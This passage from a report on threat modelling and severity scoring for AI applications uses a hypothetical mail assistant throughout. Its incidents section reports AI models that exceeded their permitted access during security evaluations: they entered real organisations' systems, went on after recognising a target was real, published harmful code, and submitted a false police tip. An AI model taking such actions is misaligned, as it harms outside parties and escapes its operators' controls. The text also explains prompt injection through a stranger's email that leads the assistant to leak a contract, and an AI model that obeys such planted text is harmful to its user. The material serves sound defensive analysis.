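It would be a mistake to read frequencies off such reports. The number of incidents in a collection is roughly a product of five quantities:

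recorded incidents = exposed systems × attacks per system × share that succeed × share that someone detects × share that someone reports

Suppose a collection contains ten incidents. If victims detect half of all successful attacks and report a fifth of those they detect, then 100 attacks succeeded. The risk to any one system would be very different if there were 200 exposed systems than if there were two million. A collection gives only the product of the five factors, and usually nobody knows any of them.

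Detection is likely to be especially poor for AI. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said conventional monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not capture prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Because models' behaviour varies, investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident. A successful evasion is by definition one the detector missed, which limits what we can conclude from the empty search of the AI Incident Database.

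### Harm without an attacker

In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed incidents that had no attacker. On July 21, OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

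The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests. In the first incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. It eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. In the second, a model that believed it was still in a simulation published harmful code, which 15 real systems ran. In the third, the model realised that its target was real and stopped.

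Nobody had planted instructions for these models or poisoned their training. Anthropic found no evidence that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own, and at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributed the incidents to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The change matters for threat modelling because a company can correct a misconfigured network, but a model that tends to do harm for its task brings that tendency into every application built on it.

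This kind of harm can also occur without a misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is far higher than six in 141,006, but neither rate predicts how often a mail assistant would misbehave. The access and the tasks differed, and in both cases the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own three incidents.

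Milder cases have come from more everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites when they should not have. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police website marked the tip as spam.

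These incidents offer an unusual check on detection, because Anthropic had transcripts of what its models did and could ask the victims whether they had noticed. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had detected anything. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Anthropic took from July 18 to September 28 to discover it, according to the police statement in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

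Even a search of the transcripts can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, that the first search missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The total across the industry is less certain. TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, and puts the real number at probably over 80. Its author co-founded a security company and doesn't list the cases, so the higher figure is unconfirmed.

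In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance that separately defines incidents in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach its operator's controls. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in a conventional cybersecurity incident a system is the target. The definition excludes actions that result from prompt injection or a backdoor, because the agent was following an adversary's instructions. To cover both the stranger's email and the agent's own mistakes, a team would therefore have to consider attackers as well as incidents that meet this definition.

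The mail assistant could leak the same contract with no attacker involved. Suppose the user asks it to get a supplier's signature by Friday. The supplier's usual contact is away, so the assistant finds another address in an old message and sends the contract there. That address belongs to someone who has since joined a competitor. A filter for hostile mail would not prevent this because every message is genuine. The approval button might help, and a rule that confidential files can go only to listed addresses would help.

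A threat model can cover this case if it specifies the task, the assistant's permissions and the mistaken assumptions the assistant might act on, instead of an attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The number of ordinary tasks then replaces the number of attempts. If a user sets 5,000 tasks a year and one in 10,000 ends in a harmful action, that user can expect a harmful action about every two years, even if nobody attacks.

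## How do practitioners analyse threats to an AI application, and would two analysts agree?

STRIDE is a Microsoft technique for finding threats, named after six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) describes it in four steps. The analyst draws the system, works out which categories apply to each part of the drawing, goes through a checklist for each, and documents the threats.

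### A conventional analysis of the mail assistant

The drawing is a data flow diagram with four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the application, processes act on data, stores hold it, and flows carry it between the other elements. A minimal diagram of the mail assistant has two external entities (the user and outside correspondents), two processes (the application software and the model) and two stores (the inbox and the files).

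It also has eight flows. Mail goes from correspondents to the inbox. The application takes in that mail, the files and the user's request, sends a prompt to the model and gets an answer. It then shows the user a summary or draft and sends approved replies to correspondents.

Next, the analyst marks trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that different people control. One runs between the correspondents and the inbox, since anyone can send mail. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, another runs between the user's files and the vendor.

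Only some categories apply to each kind of element. External entities get spoofing and repudiation, stores and flows get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes get all six. The small diagram therefore produces 4 + 6 + 24 + 12 = 46 combinations to check. These are some of the threats an analyst might find:

| Category | Threat to the mail assistant | Usual mitigation |
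|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger sends mail under a colleague's address | Check the sending domain's digital signature |
| Tampering | An intruder changes the bank details in a stored invoice | Restrict who can edit the files |
| Repudiation | The user denies having approved a reply | Log each approval |
| Information disclosure | Someone on the network reads mail on its way to the inbox | Encrypt the connection |
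| Denial of service | A flood of long emails uses up the day's budget for running the model | Limit the volume of mail per sender |
| Elevation of privilege | A bug lets one user's assistant search another user's files | Check permissions on every search |

The analyst also records assumptions, because they determine which threats apply. For instance, if the mail provider encrypts every connection, the analyst can rule out eavesdropping.

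### Where ordinary language breaks the steps

Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to send over a contract. The email passes all three checks on the flow from the correspondent to the inbox, because nobody altered it on the way, nobody else read it, and it is too short to cause an overload. The stranger may also have used their real name, in which case there is no spoofing.

The threat arises when the application puts the email into a prompt and the model treats it as a request. One analyst might record this as elevation of privilege, because the stranger can act with the user's permissions. Another might call it tampering with the prompt, and a third might call it information disclosure, because a contract leaks. All three labels are defensible, so analysts who find the same threat can still produce different lists.

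The trust boundary on the diagram also fails, because it separates outside mail from the application but nothing separates the two inside the prompt. Microsoft's newer guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, therefore treats prompt assembly as a security boundary. If the model is permanently open to manipulation, as David C advises developers to assume, the most important boundary is between the model and its tools.

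According to Microsoft, conventional threat modelling assumes that a team can remove a risk completely, whereas threat modelling for AI tries to limit the damage when the model fails. The same input can produce different outputs, so the team also has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare failures.

*ThreMoLIA* (2025), which presents a method for applications that contain language models, warns in its review of earlier work that ordinary security practice is likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to the model. One response is to keep STRIDE and reinterpret its categories, as *LLM in the Middle* (2025) does. Its severity ratings depend heavily on assumptions. For example, it rates an attack that wastes the model's tokens as more severe when the attacker has no privileges than when the attacker has high privileges.

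### Methods made for AI systems

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is guidance written for Microsoft's own security reviews. Marshall and colleagues tell teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised the training data and its supplier, and they provide questions such as how the team would notice. They also list attacks and rate the severity of most of them. For example, they rate targeted poisoning "critical" and indiscriminate poisoning "important".

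The result is a roughly ranked list, but the severity bands mostly depend on the type of attack rather than the application. A targeted misclassification is rated critical whether the model sorts holiday photographs or medical scans. One of the review questions asks whether the team has defined a well-formed input. This is useful for a model that reads sensor data, but less so for a mail assistant, where any message in any language is well formed. Marshall and colleagues cite research showing that the attacks work, but that research doesn't show whether teams that use the guidance find more threats.

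Under Microsoft's newer guidance, teams start with assets and decide what the system must never do. They set priorities by impact alone and use likelihood only to choose the response. Microsoft justifies this by scale, since a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. But this is an argument for counting failures properly. At three billion interactions a day, that failure happens 3,000 times, and multiplying that by the harm per failure gives an appropriately large number. The more practical worry, that teams will dismiss a severe risk because its probability looks tiny, seems right. The method ranks threats without numbers, and Microsoft reports no trial of it.

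Other methods begin with known attacks. ATLAS, a knowledge base from the US non-profit MITRE, describes the steps of attacks on AI and common techniques for each step. An analyst picks an attack and checks whether the product has weaknesses that would allow every step. MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025 for systems of AI agents, divides a system into seven layers and lists threats to each. Both help analysts list threats, but neither measures how strong a defence is.

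Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, object that analysts who start from attacks must go through the product again for each new attack. Their method, developed at Intel, starts instead from eight types of asset, such as inputs, outputs and model parameters, and nine capabilities an attacker could have over them. Four of the capabilities are levels of read access, from seeing the whole asset to noticing only that something uses it.

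In this method, an attacker who fully controls one component usually has weaker control of the whole. The stranger can write anything in their own email, but can only *contribute* to the model's input, which also contains the developer's instructions and the user's request. Through that input, the stranger can *influence* the output. If a new attack appears that needs only the ability to contribute to the input, the analyst already knows that the mail assistant is exposed.

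The eight assets and nine capabilities give 72 pairs to check, so an analyst can tell when the analysis is complete, though only relative to the method's own categories. The capabilities are labels that describe an attacker's access in finer grades, but they don't measure it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues demonstrate the method on one application that retrieves company documents for a language model.

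ThreatFinderAI, described in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024), goes furthest in quantifying threats. It is a diagram editor with 72 symbols for AI-related assets. The tool looks up each asset in catalogues such as ATLAS and one from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and suggests threats and countermeasures. Users can then estimate each threat's frequency and cost, and the tool simulates the losses.

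The researchers tested the threat-finding part on a platform for clinical data. Four experts identified 44 threats, then seven people without security expertise analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, had found all the relevant threats. This is encouraging, but the tool's library of 96 threats already contained all 44, so participants only had to select threats, not discover them. The researchers say users still have to discard less relevant suggestions, but they do not count how many irrelevant ones each participant kept.

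The simulated losses come from a law firm that was considering using a language model to draft letters. The estimates allowed for at most one copyright dispute in ten years, with 95% confidence, at a cost of 200,000 to 300,000 Swiss francs. The tool's pessimistic figure, which losses should exceed only a fifth of the time, was 582,141 francs. That is nearly twice the highest estimate for one dispute, so the simulation must often have produced two. This is possible because the tool draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit. The figure therefore depends on a guess and the choice of formula, and von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet prove such estimates correct for AI.

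Even so, ThreatFinderAI has been tested more than STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani's method for applying the six STRIDE categories to machine-learning assets. STRIDE-AI also produces a list, which the analyst compiles by hand. According to von der Assen and colleagues, STRIDE-AI's evaluation covered one use case and involved no users.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compares three methods by applying them to a small company's system and counting how many of the relevant risks in OWASP's top ten each one covers. This is a coarse test of completeness, because an analyst who finds one route for prompt injection gets the same credit as one who finds all six.

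### Would two analysts find the same threats?

The most detailed evidence on completeness concerns ordinary software. Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's system over three years. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams, after about seven hours of lectures. Each team chose to analyse the whole system or a part of it, and two researchers marked the reports. They calculated two scores:

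precision = correct threats ÷ (correct + incorrect threats)

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct + missed threats)

Average precision was 0.81 and average recall 0.36. The teams were mostly right about the threats they reported, but they missed almost two-thirds of those in the checklist they had been using. Some of the variation between teams could come from their choice of what to analyse, so it helps to group them by that choice:

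| What the team analysed | Correct threats, by team | Missed threats, by team |
|---|---|---|
| The part for journalists and managers | 8, 13, 16, 18 | 52, 47, 44, 44 |
| The whole system | 13, 15, 22 | 48, 45, 38 |
| The part for consumers and advertisers | 15, 38, 53 | 45, 22, 2 |

In the last group, one team found more than three times as many threats as another. The researchers found no link between hours spent and correct threats found, so extra time doesn't explain such differences. The team with 53 correct threats also reported 15 incorrect ones, the most of any team.

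The study does not report how many threats any two teams had in common, but the overlap can be roughly estimated. There were about 60 threats to find. If two teams each find 36% of them independently, each finds about 22, and they share only about eight. The real overlap is probably larger, because some threats are easier to spot than others. Still, in the two categories with the most omissions, the researchers saw no particular threat that teams repeatedly missed. This suggests that teams missed different threats, in which case merging several independent analyses would help a lot.

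People agreed much more when they judged threats that someone else had written down. The two markers disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 threats, although they had first agreed on which ones applied. The weak point is therefore finding the threats, so an organisation that has a second expert review a finished list will probably catch few of the threats it omits.

The markers counted a threat as correct only if it corresponded to an entry in the STRIDE catalogue. They would have counted a real threat that the catalogue lacked as a mistake. The recall of 0.36 therefore measures only how many of the known threats teams found, and a new kind of application, such as one that uses AI, has more unknown ones.

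In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall was 0.31. Professionals might do better, but the students' training was longer than the two hours that most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly received.

Later studies show that the procedure affects what analysts find. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two versions of STRIDE in industry. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats, while those who left it until the end found more medium and low-priority ones. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) measures productivity and precision but does not account for missed threats.

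### Threat models drafted by language models

Repeatability should be easy to test with language models, since a researcher can give one the same diagram twenty times and compare the results. However, several recent studies set models a narrower task. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the names of six network threats and asked which STRIDE categories applied. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) also used six threats, all to 5G mobile networks. It found invented content, invalid labels and explanations that contradicted their labels in the models' answers.

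Neither study tested an AI application, and classifying a threat that someone has already named is a different task from finding it. The models in the 2025 study are several generations old, so any errors they made are weak evidence of what current models can do.

*AegisShield* (2025) comes closer to the full task. It has an AI model draft threats and scores how similar they are to the threats in experts' case studies. The score measures agreement with experts rather than completeness, so a draft loses nothing by omitting threats the experts missed, and a real threat they missed looks like an error if the draft includes it. If many companies use the same AI model, their threat models may match only because they share its gaps, as can happen with analysts who share a checklist.

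### How OWASP ranked its top ten

These experiments compare analysts with a checklist or with experts. By contrast, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says it tested experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks the main security risks of software built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement.

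Neither that announcement nor the project's page for *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* gives the weights. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the full document, reports that a vote of practitioners counted for three-quarters and incident data for a quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used automated classifiers to select 6,639 with enough detail to sort.

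The vote and the incident data differed most visibly on prompt injection. Practitioners ranked it first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Misinformation ranked near the top in the incident data but near the bottom in the vote, which OWASP takes as a sign that practitioners underrate it.

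Both explanations may be right, but the counts don't establish either. Like any low incident count, the one for prompt injection could equally reflect few attempts or poor detection and reporting. OWASP treats that low count as evidence of good defences, but treats the high count in the other case as evidence of high risk. If the data can't lower experts' opinion of a risk, they are only a partial check on that opinion.

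The published weights are also not enough to reproduce the ranking. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data. If OWASP had averaged the ranks with these weights, it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. Invicti says that the vote and the data fully agree on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If both placed it second, it would score 2, ahead of prompt injection. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, such as shares of the vote, or adjusted the result by judgement.

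The list ranks risks across the industry. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. This risk matters a great deal for the mail assistant but hardly at all for a writing aid without tools.

### What practitioners want from a threat model

Practitioners often don't aim for a complete or repeatable analysis. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations about conventional systems between August 2022 and February 2023. STRIDE was the most common technique, but teams didn't necessarily apply it systematically, and one participant complained that the work grows quickly with the number of data flows. Teams generally had no strict criteria for when to stop, and a session usually ended when nobody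 could think of another threat or the team had covered every element.

Teams mostly followed up on threat models ad hoc and seldom updated them, although penetration tests often revealed problems they had left unresolved. By contrast, *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) includes following up on mitigations in the goal of the activity. Organisations that used machine learning were no better prepared at the time. Most of the 28 that Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed for a 2020 paper lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

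The Dutch participants defended their loose approach by saying that its value lies mainly in the process, which teaches developers to think about attacks and helps them discuss security with each other. Several participants feared that strict requirements would turn the exercise into box-ticking, and one expected people to stop writing things down. The informal approach has also had successes. Participants said that in one case, threat modelling during the purchase of a system later prevented a ransomware attack.

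The student experiment offers some support for this view. In the third year, teams wrote security requirements for login and data access both before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team assumed that a login existed. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. Scandariato and colleagues call these observations preliminary, since there were only four teams and no comparison group. An extra round of thinking without STRIDE might also have helped.

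But the students in the first two years didn't seem to realise how many threats they had missed. A team can leave a session with a better understanding of its system and too much confidence in its list of threats. For the mail assistant's developers, it may be enough to discover that the model can call the send function while a stranger's text is in its prompt. A company deciding whether to buy the assistant wasn't in the session and has only the document, so it needs to know what the document leaves out.

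## Can severity scores measure how strong a defence is?

Threat models often give each threat a severity score, a number or band that ranks how serious it is. Teams use these scores to decide what to fix first. A good defence should make a threat less serious, so the drop in the score might seem to measure the defence's strength.

### How the scores work

The best-known system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. An analyst picks a value for each of eight metrics, and a formula turns the values into a base score from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 is the newest, but Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, describe version 3.1 as still the most used. In version 3.1, four metrics describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw:

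| Metric | What it records | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker can strike from | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.22 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |

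exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Three more metrics rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as None (0), Low (0.22) or High (0.56):

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability))

The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 or above are Critical. The eighth metric, scope, records whether an attack affects resources beyond the vulnerable component's security authority. If it does, a modified formula gives a higher score.

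Suppose a user asks the mail assistant for a summary of the inbox, and a stranger's email makes the assistant send out a confidential contract. The attack comes over the network, has low complexity, needs no privileges and requires the user to do something. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84. The harm to confidentiality is High and there is no other harm, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The score is 6.5, or Medium.

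A defence can change this score only by moving a metric from one category to another. An analyst might decide that a filter on incoming mail raises the attack complexity to High, which lowers the score to 5.3. The score would be the same whether the filter stopped half of all attacks or all but one in a million.

The approval button leaves the score at 6.5, because the user already had to ask for the summary, so user interaction is Required with or without the button. If the assistant instead processed new mail automatically, adding the button would lower the score from 7.5 to 6.5. How carefully the user reads each message doesn't affect the score in either case.

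Strictly speaking, neither defence belongs in the base score, which is supposed to describe the flaw wherever it occurs. CVSS has optional scores for local circumstances, but *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) found that only 55% of surveyed CVSS users used them at work. FIRST says that CVSS measures severity, not risk, but 56% of the respondents used it in their risk assessments.

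Three other systems work differently:

- **DREAD** averages five ratings out of ten, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
- **The OWASP Risk Rating** combines likelihood with impact. Likelihood covers the attackers' skill, motivation, opportunity and numbers, and how easy the flaw is to find and exploit. Impact covers technical and business harm. One likelihood factor, the difficulty of detecting the attack, comes close to rating a defence.
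- **SSVC** (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) uses a decision tree instead of a number. A supplier answers questions such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether an attack could threaten public safety. The answers lead to one of four decisions about a patch: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate.

### Do experienced people give the same scores?

Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who used CVSS at work each to score four vulnerabilities from a set of eight. The participants disagreed about basic properties such as the attack vector. For a Chrome flaw exploited through a malicious download, about 70% chose Network and 30% chose Local.

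In another case, an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs when somebody visits. This resembles the mail assistant, where the attacker plants text and waits for the user to do something ordinary. Under the official guidance, user interaction is Required because the victim has to visit the page, but only 58% of participants chose that value. Whether the approval button affects the mail assistant's score depends on the same judgement.

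Participants split about 60 to 40 on Scope for all five vulnerabilities where the researchers examined it. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Recording a change of scope would raise the mail assistant's score from 6.5 to 7.4, and its band from Medium to High.

Nine months later, 59 participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. An organisation that scored a flaw before and after installing a defence could therefore see the band change even if the defence had no effect.

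These figures probably overstate the disagreement in ordinary use. Wunder and colleagues chose metrics that experts had already described as difficult. Participants also scored alone, whereas 55% said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work. However, the vulnerabilities included the three most dangerous types on a widely used industry list, so the difficult cases are also common.

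Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the documentation while scoring scored more accurately, but about 30% had never read it. One participant chose Physical as the attack vector because it produced the low score that seemed right.

Earlier studies also found inconsistent scores. Wunder and colleagues describe a survey by Holm and Afridi in which 38% of evaluations differed in severity from the official US vulnerability database. In an experiment by Allodi and colleagues, security experts and security students were more accurate than computer science students, but their scores still varied widely. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) suggests that scores differ partly because the metrics require different skills. Judging the attack vector, for example, requires knowledge of how an application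 handles network traffic.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the scores are useful. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that earlier research on consistency did not test how well the scores help organisations manage real vulnerabilities.

### Arithmetic on ranked categories

CVSS also does arithmetic on categories that only have an order. High is worse than Low by an undefined amount, but the formula gives each an exact weight. Wunder and colleagues report Spring and colleagues' objection that nobody has justified the formula empirically or theoretically.

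The choice of weights can change which flaw a team fixes first. Suppose one flaw does High harm to confidentiality alone, while another does Low harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. If both are as easy to exploit as the flaw in the mail assistant, they score 6.5 and 6.3. Raising the weight for Low from 0.22 to 0.25 keeps the categories in the same order but raises the second flaw's score to 6.6, so it ranks first. When analysts use CVSS values in attack trees, their results also depend on these weights.

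Differences between scores are hard to interpret. A defence that lowers a score from 7.5 to 6.5 hasn't necessarily removed 13% of the risk, or as much risk as a defence that lowers another score from 4.0 to 3.0.

### Scoring attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether these scoring systems suit attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, poisoning and model extraction. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) scored every attack under CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. The researchers averaged the three answers and reviewed the reasoning behind them.

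Many of the individual factors hardly varied. The CVSS attack vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and under SSVC, 53 had a working demonstration but no active exploitation. DREAD's damage ratings were mostly 7, 8 or 9. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the scoring systems cannot adequately distinguish these attacks. They suggest that future systems include attack success rates, but acknowledge these are hard to measure.

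The results only partly support that conclusion. If nearly all the attacks arrive over a network, nearly all should have the same attack vector. The final scores also varied more than the factors did. CVSS scores for the eight prompt injection attacks ranged from 5.9 to 9.3, spanning three severity bands. SSVC is a better example of the problem, since it recommended immediate action for seven of the eight.

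The scoring procedure could also have affected how much the scores varied. Averaging three answers pulls scores towards the middle. But when GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores, the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed some of the numbers. This adds variation that may not reflect any difference between the attacks.

Some of the published scores are also wrong. One jailbreak is listed with a CVSS score of 5.4 (Medium), but the formula gives 3.7 (Low) for the metric values printed beside it.

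Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine conventional vulnerabilities that already had official scores. By my count, the models' values matched the official ones exactly for seven of the nine under CVSS, but for only one under SSVC. The vulnerabilities date from 2014 to 2019, so the official scores may have been in the models' training data.

### Can language models do the scoring?

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested how well eight models score severity, using 240 real reports of software flaws for which the vendor and the reporter had agreed a CVSS score. The best combination of model and prompt put 49.6% of the reports in the right severity band, compared with 39.2% for answering Medium every time. Additional training raised the best result to 56.3%, but Feng and colleagues call that figure optimistic because they used the test reports to choose the training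 settings.

Most errors were scores that were too high. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included an example, no model rated more than one of the 25 Low reports as Low. Feng and colleagues explain that a high score needs only one plausible route to serious harm, whereas a low score requires ruling out every worse route, and reports rarely contain enough information for that.

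One report showed that a website let users change their email address without a password. A newer model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the report never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers separated the reporter's claims from the observed effects, the same model scored it 4.2.

Models also make arithmetic mistakes. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, without additional training, a model's written score matched the score calculated from its own metric values in only 3.4% of cases. Ordinary software can do this calculation, but here that raised the average error from 1.58 points to 2.08, because the metric values were less accurate than the model's written scores.

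*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on more than 31,000 vulnerabilities. The models tended to get the same ones wrong, so combining their answers helped only slightly. This weakens the case for averaging the outputs of three models, as Mansour Bahar and Wazan did.

Many of the models in these studies are several generations old, and current ones may do much better, but testing them would still require reliable scores for comparison. Feng and colleagues found that two published scores for the same flaw disagreed in three of the four cases they examined closely. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found none that tested with human analysts whether the models' explanations were usable. It recommends using models to gather evidence for analysts,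 which seems sensible. A model can quickly suggest values and reasons for an analyst to check, but its score is not an independent measurement.

### A severity score that includes defences

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is designed for AI agents and has an explicit term for mitigations. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March, and it appears still to be the latest. The calculation starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift, called the AARS, for features of the agent that could make the flaw more harmful:

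AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The ratings cover autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changes of identity, work with other agents and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical.

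Suppose the mail assistant has a flaw with a CVSS 4.0 score of 6.0. The user has turned off approval, and the assistant can send mail to any address. An analyst might rate autonomy, tools and natural language at 1 each, and context, unpredictability and opacity at 0.5 each. The other four are 0, so the factor sum is 4.5. With a demonstration available, the calculation is:

AARS = (10 − 6.0) × 0.45 × 0.97 = 1.746

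unmitigated score = 6.0 + 1.746 = 7.7 after rounding (High)

score with the strongest mitigation = 7.746 × 0.67 = 5.2 after rounding (Medium)

The analyst chooses the mitigation factor from three levels. The default is 1.00, which applies if mitigations are absent or ineffective. The factor is 0.83 if they are incomplete, can't be enforced reliably or have not been validated against realistic misuse. It is 0.67 if they are effective, have been validated and work consistently under real operating conditions.

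Requiring validation is an improvement on counting a defence because it exists. But OWASP does not specify what test, attacker, number of attempts or success rate would count as validation. All ten of its worked examples use a factor of 1.00, so none shows how an analyst would justify a lower one. The standard report format has a field for the mitigation factor but no dedicated field for the evidence behind it. One analyst might accept a vendor's test against 50 old attacks, while another might insist on a month of attacks by skilled testers.

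A mitigation can lower a score by no more than about a third, to 0.67 of its original value. OWASP justifies this limit by saying that agents behave unpredictably, so some risk always remains, and describes it as provisional until organisations report data on how well mitigations work. Under this limit, a flaw that scores 6.0 or more before mitigation cannot reach the Low band unless the analyst also changes the other inputs, even if the developer removes the assistant's ability to send anything.

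Some controls do change those inputs. Under OWASP's rules, having a human approve every action lowers the autonomy rating from 1 to 0, and restricting tools to an approved list, or allowlist, lowers the tools rating from 1 to 0.5. An analyst could also count either control as a strong mitigation, and OWASP has no rule against counting it twice. The mail assistant's score then depends on where the analyst records the control:

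| How the analyst records the control | Approval button | Tool allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| As a lower factor rating only | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| As a strong mitigation only | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Both | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The same button lowers the score by 0.3 points in one place and 2.5 in the other. This is a larger problem than double counting, which makes a small difference here.

OWASP says that AIVSS scores are ordinal: they give an order, but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. It tells users not to average scores and to treat those in the same severity band as equivalent. Yet the formula adds, subtracts and multiplies the CVSS score and the factor ratings as if they were quantities. Because the scores are ordinal, the limit of a third doesn't mean that mitigations can remove only a third of the risk. A defence that stopped 99% of attacks and one that stopped 90%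 could both get the 0.67 factor.

### The case for a rough ranking

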